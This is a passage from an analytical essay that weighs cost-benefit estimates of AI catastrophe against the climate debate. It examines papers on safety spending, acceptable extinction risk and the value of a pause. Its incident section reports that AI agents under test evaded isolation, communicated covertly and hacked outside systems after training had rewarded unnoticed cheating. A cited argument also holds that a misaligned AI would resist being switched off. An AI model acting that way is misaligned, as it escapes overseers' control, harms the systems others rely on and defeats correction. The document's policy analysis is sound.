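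This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants rated each harm separately, so they could call all of them serious. In the first two studies they also ranked outcomes, though Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim with the separate ratings. In a harder test, people would have to divide a fixed budget among AI risks, much as Hagmann and colleagues offered a nudge alongside a carbon tax.

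Governments and funders do have to set priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Critics sometimes assume the answer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to their claim that talk of extinction drives hype and investment with a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

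AI safety research, at least, doesn't seem to have focused mainly on extinction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical safety techniques. Kasirzadeh still thinks a narrow focus on extinction sidelines engineers who are fixing today's systems.

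Narayanan and Kapoor write that when OpenAI's agents hacked other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the story got far less coverage than Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The hacks had received little coverage even before he resigned, so the difference shows what journalists find exciting but not that his resignation took attention from the hacks.

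### Did every incident involve a model under test?

The Breakthrough writers say every high-profile incident involved models in training, in settings meant to test their limits. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

The best-known case fits this description. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* how a swarm of OpenAI agents found ways to communicate from inside a training environment meant to keep them apart in July 2026. They then hacked OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Breakthrough writers explain that training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed, and that OpenAI had then set the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured enclosure, with the safeguards it uses in its products switched off. Anthropic disclosed break-ins at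 three organisations the same month, and according to the Anadolu Agency these also happened during badly configured tests.

Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two more cases that came to light later, a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a June breach of the Australian government's Medicare portal. Even if these also began as tests, that would be little comfort to the people who rely on the portal. The Breakthrough writers compare such episodes to test flights, which push an aircraft until something fails. But test flights are supposed to avoid endangering people on the ground, and these incidents involved systems that other people rely on.

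The institute cites both cases as examples of the risk that incidents go unreported. OpenAI didn't know about the July attack until Hugging Face told it. So the lack of known incidents with commercial models is weaker evidence of their safety than it seems. Developers also switch off safeguards mainly for tests, so incidents would probably appear in tests first whether or not the commercial models were safe.

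The July attack also weakens an assumption behind the normal-technology view. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, which they expect to be slow, rather than from development, but no customer was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The software engineer Barak Gila had argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI risk is like climate change, "real, but not existential". The first safeguard he listed was to keep models off the internet while developers train and test them.

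Misalignment has also affected a model meant for customers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. Sceptics can fairly answer that the checks worked, since OpenAI caught the problem before release.

The year's misuse cases support the Breakthrough essay better. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* lists several that Anthropic had disclosed: Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships, China had used it to watch the Uyghur minority, and military researchers had tried to use it to develop bioweapons. GZERO calls these "crisis risks" and says they justify anxiety and regulation but not bunkers.

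### How officials and companies used the argument

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower AI development in the United States and China. GZERO reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him, and that President Trump rejected the idea because America might lose its lead over China. Senator Hagel had made a similar objection about developing countries in his resolution against Kyoto.

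Other officials and executives played down the danger itself. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) names David Sacks, a former White House adviser who is still influential there, among those who minimise safety concerns. It also describes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a leading opponent of a slowdown. Mowshowitz, a critic of Huang, says Huang treats safety as an engineering problem and expects the companies to solve it. Narayanan and Kapoor also call deception by AI systems an engineering problem, but they want governments to require transparency and fund research on the risks.

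That September the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, and it funds much of the work on AI safety. It began with a focus on global poverty. Like the Copenhagen Consensus, it compares causes by their expected benefits. Many of its members have come to prioritise preventing AI catastrophe, so ranking causes by expected benefit doesn't always favour cheap and certain projects over preventing unlikely disasters.

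The AI debate differs most from the climate debate in how companies have behaved. The American Petroleum Institute paid for studies that counted only the costs of cutting emissions, whereas the heads of leading AI companies themselves asked for AI development to slow down. Some suspect their motives. GZERO points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, so they benefited if investors thought their products were immensely powerful, and that a slowdown would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres. The industry was also divided. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had co-founded a political fund that campaigns against supporters of AI regulation.

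In late September the leading companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Mowshowitz says gave them permission to agree on common standards. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by mid-November, he reports in *AI #195*. Later that month, according to his *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how its models' basic training had improved over time, asked its competitors to do the same, and proposed using such figures to pace development.

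## 2023 to 2026: cost-benefit calculations of AI catastrophe, and where the climate comparison fails

Cost-benefit analysis, the climate critics' own tool, can justify spending a lot on AI safety. It can do so without the dismal theorem or any concern for distant generations. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

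to each person. That is more than a year of American income per head, which is about $85,000.

Governments use the same arithmetic for ordinary safety rules. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, valued at $50 billion. People know what they get for the money with airbags, but the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole AI risk, and nobody knows how to do that or what it would cost.

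### Jones on how much to spend

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, tried to allow for this. He has since gone on leave to work at Anthropic, though both of the papers discussed here predate the move. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagined people dividing their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. In his main case the risk is

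risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^k)

where k is total safety spending, measured in years of GDP. Half of the 1% risk is beyond anyone's control, and each year's worth of GDP halves what is left of the rest.

Jones concluded that the best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, even with no weight on future generations. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

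These figures fail a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a units error in the March 2025 draft. Jones's formula counts spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life ten times too valuable relative to spending. If this is corrected and his other assumptions are kept, the first dollar of safety spending returns only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. His 15.8% is roughly the right answer for a risk of 10%, not 1%. A rough recalculation of the simulations gives zero as the best amount in more than four fifths of the runs, or in about half if the risk can be as high as 10%.

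Jones repeated the 8% average in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school and said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He could still be right that spending should be much higher. His formula gives early spending little effect, since $31 billion, or 0.1% of American GDP, would remove only 0.07% of the risk that money can remove. A young field probably has cheaper ways to reduce risk than that. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 a person and pay for itself if it removed 0.085 percentage points of risk, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under Jones's formula it would remove less than half of that, but he chose the formula for convenience and had no data to fit it to.

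### A $400 billion programme against several catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley started from a list of actual policies. They considered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and counted only disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They estimated that funding the whole list for a decade would cost the United States less than $400 billion and lower the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points.

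With a world population of up to 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the disaster. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which leaves a net benefit of $246 billion. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

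They chose cautious values for everything except perhaps the 0.1 points, which is their own judgement. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That claim is modest, but its modesty isn't evidence that the programme would achieve this.

The total is also weak evidence about AI, because at most $10 billion of it is for AI safety and most of the rest is for biological threats. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost just for making another pandemic like Covid-19 less likely. They call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

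### A one-in-three chance of catastrophe for 45 times the income

Besides spending on safety, a cost-benefit calculation has to count how much richer AI could make people. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk those gains would justify. In his example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. After 40 years people would be about 45 times richer (1.1^40), or 55 times with the continuous compounding Jones uses. The chance of surviving that long is 0.99^40, or about 67%, which leaves a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

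Whether the bet is worth taking depends on how much good the extra money does. Jones used American safety policy to set the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption. In the table, c is consumption compared with today's, and death counts as zero.

| Well-being | Today | After 40 years, for survivors | Average, allowing for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: 6 + ln(c) | 6 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
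| Bounded: 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.98 | 4.7 |

With logarithmic well-being, every doubling of income adds the same amount, however rich people already are, so the bet is worth taking. With the bounded version, which has the same shape as the curve in the Weitzman examples, well-being can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would justify no more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Under this version, the best choice is to use this AI for only four and a half years, which would make people 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction.

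Even under the logarithmic version, the bet is a bad one from the start if the yearly risk is 2%, because a year of growth adds 0.1 to well-being while the risk takes away 2% of 6, or 0.12. Jones preferred bounded well-being, partly because under the logarithmic version, infinite consumption would justify almost any chance of extinction.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. In a second model with bounded well-being, Jones found that people should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%. Someone who doesn't discount the future and expects to live twice as long would accept even a 50% risk.

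Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people disagree. He also compares using AI now with never using it. If a few years of research would make AI safer, people could get most of the extra years of life at a lower risk by waiting.

### A much stricter limit, and why it is too strict

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also found that the acceptable risk of extinction depends on whether well-being has a ceiling. In their main example, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28% if well-being has a ceiling. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) With logarithmic well-being, which has no ceiling, it is 45%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

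The 0.28% is much too low. Reproducing their table requires setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times the bare minimum for survival. People that rich are already so close to the upper limit of well-being that further growth is worth almost nothing to them. This setting also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones's figure is six. Using six in their formula raises the acceptable risk to about 16%. That is still well below one in three, so their rejection of very large gambles is better supported than the 0.28% figure.

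### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate one. Growiec and Prettner break it into four questions. Will AI that can do every job arrive (p₁)? Will it take over the main decisions (p₂)? Will its goals conflict with human interests (p₃)? If they don't at first, will it fail to correct them when that changes (p₄)? The total is then

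p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The total is 5% if every answer is 30%, 19% if every answer is 50%, and 45% if every answer is 70%. The formula helps people see where they disagree, but the answers are still guesses. Growiec and Prettner chose theirs to match the totals that well-known experts had already given.

Surveys don't solve this problem. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models instead. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human answers ran from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers are closer to one opinion than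 to 241 independent ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such numbers also appears in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk. Applied strictly, the objection would also rule out a confident estimate of zero. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the narrower criticism that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without asking whether it would have any reason to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that estimates often differ because people have different time periods or outcomes in mind.

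### Safety research against a pause

The next table shows how much a policy must reduce the risk to be worth its cost, which can be calculated without choosing a probability. Each life is valued at $10 million, without discounting. For the first kind of delay, the calculation assumes that AI would otherwise add one percentage point to growth each year, so a year's delay leaves incomes 1% lower for 40 years.

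| Policy | Cost per American | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of safety research | $30 | 0.0003 points |
| 1% of GDP on safety for ten years | $8,500 | 0.085 points |
| One-year delay to faster growth | $34,000 | 0.34 points |
| One-year delay to halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% | $50,000 | 0.5 points |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.38%, or about 0.05% a decade. Even at that level, the $10 billion of research is worthwhile if it removes 0.6% of the risk, but none of the other policies could be, because each would have to remove more risk than exists. If the risk is 5%, a one-year delay is worth its cost if it removes about a tenth of that risk.

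People who disagree enormously about the probability of catastrophe can therefore still agree to pay for research, while the case for a pause depends heavily on whose estimate is right. The objection that many catastrophes compete for the same money is also weak at $30 a person. But the research has to work, and it could even do harm if it made developers overconfident.

The last two rows probably overstate the losses from a pause, because new medicines and faster growth wouldn't arrive all at once. How much risk a pause removes depends on when it happens and how people use the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period in which AI improves very rapidly. A one-month pause at the start raises a 50% chance of survival to 56%, or to about 65% if companies move their research computers to safety work. After about 16 months, a further pause makes things worse, because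 the existing AI is already dangerous and new knowledge can prevent less future risk. These results come from one invented scenario, but they suggest that a late pause can be much less useful than an early one.

### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate and AI risk differ most obviously in their evidence. Physical measurements support the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity, but there is no comparable range for AI. Weitzman and Nordhaus both admitted that economists rely on judgement to estimate the damage from very high temperatures. AI risk therefore resembles the least certain part of climate economics, but without well-measured physics to support it.

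AI could also do its damage much sooner than climate change. Changing the discount rate from 5% to 1.5% makes a loss a century away count thirty times as much, but a loss ten years away only 1.4 times as much. The dispute over discount rates that divided Cline from Mendelsohn and Stern from Nordhaus therefore hardly matters here. Schelling's question about why people born in 2080 should come before those alive now hardly matters either, because most of the potential victims are already alive. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life Americans would gain from preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025.

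Their calculation works even though it ignores every life outside the United States. When the Trump administration left out foreign climate damage, the social cost of carbon fell from $50 to $7. A government that cares only about its own citizens has a much weaker reason to cut emissions than to prevent human extinction. It may still hesitate to slow AI development alone, because rivals could continue, and Jones describes AI companies as facing the same problem.

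The chance to learn and change course is harder to compare. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and if climate sensitivity is high, scientists may need more than 80 years to estimate it precisely. With AI, new evidence arrives within months, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This speed favours Nordhaus's approach of acting moderately and adjusting later, at least for misuse and accidents that people can survive. But Growiec and Prettner argue that people would get no second attempt after a misaligned AI took control, because it wouldn't let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Developers would have to learn enough from weaker systems, which may fail in different ways.

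Climate policy also has a convenient unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, which does about the same damage wherever it comes from. Governments can therefore tax it and let companies find the cheapest cuts. Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI to pay for safety research. That could raise money, but the same chip can be used to schedule hospital appointments or to train a dangerous model, so the tax would target the danger poorly. The strongest reason for a modest carbon tax was that the first tonnes were cheap to cut, and governments can't easily find similarly cheap reductions in AI risk.

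A household that switches from coal to solar power still has electricity, but a pause in AI has no such substitute, because the abilities that might cure diseases are closely related to those that might make AI dangerous. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a pause would sacrifice few benefits and prevent little harm. If it turns out to be extraordinary, both the lost benefits and the danger could be enormous. The critics' argument about costs is therefore stronger against a long pause in AI than against replacing coal. It is much weaker against safety research, which costs very little by comparison and doesn't require giving up AI's benefits.
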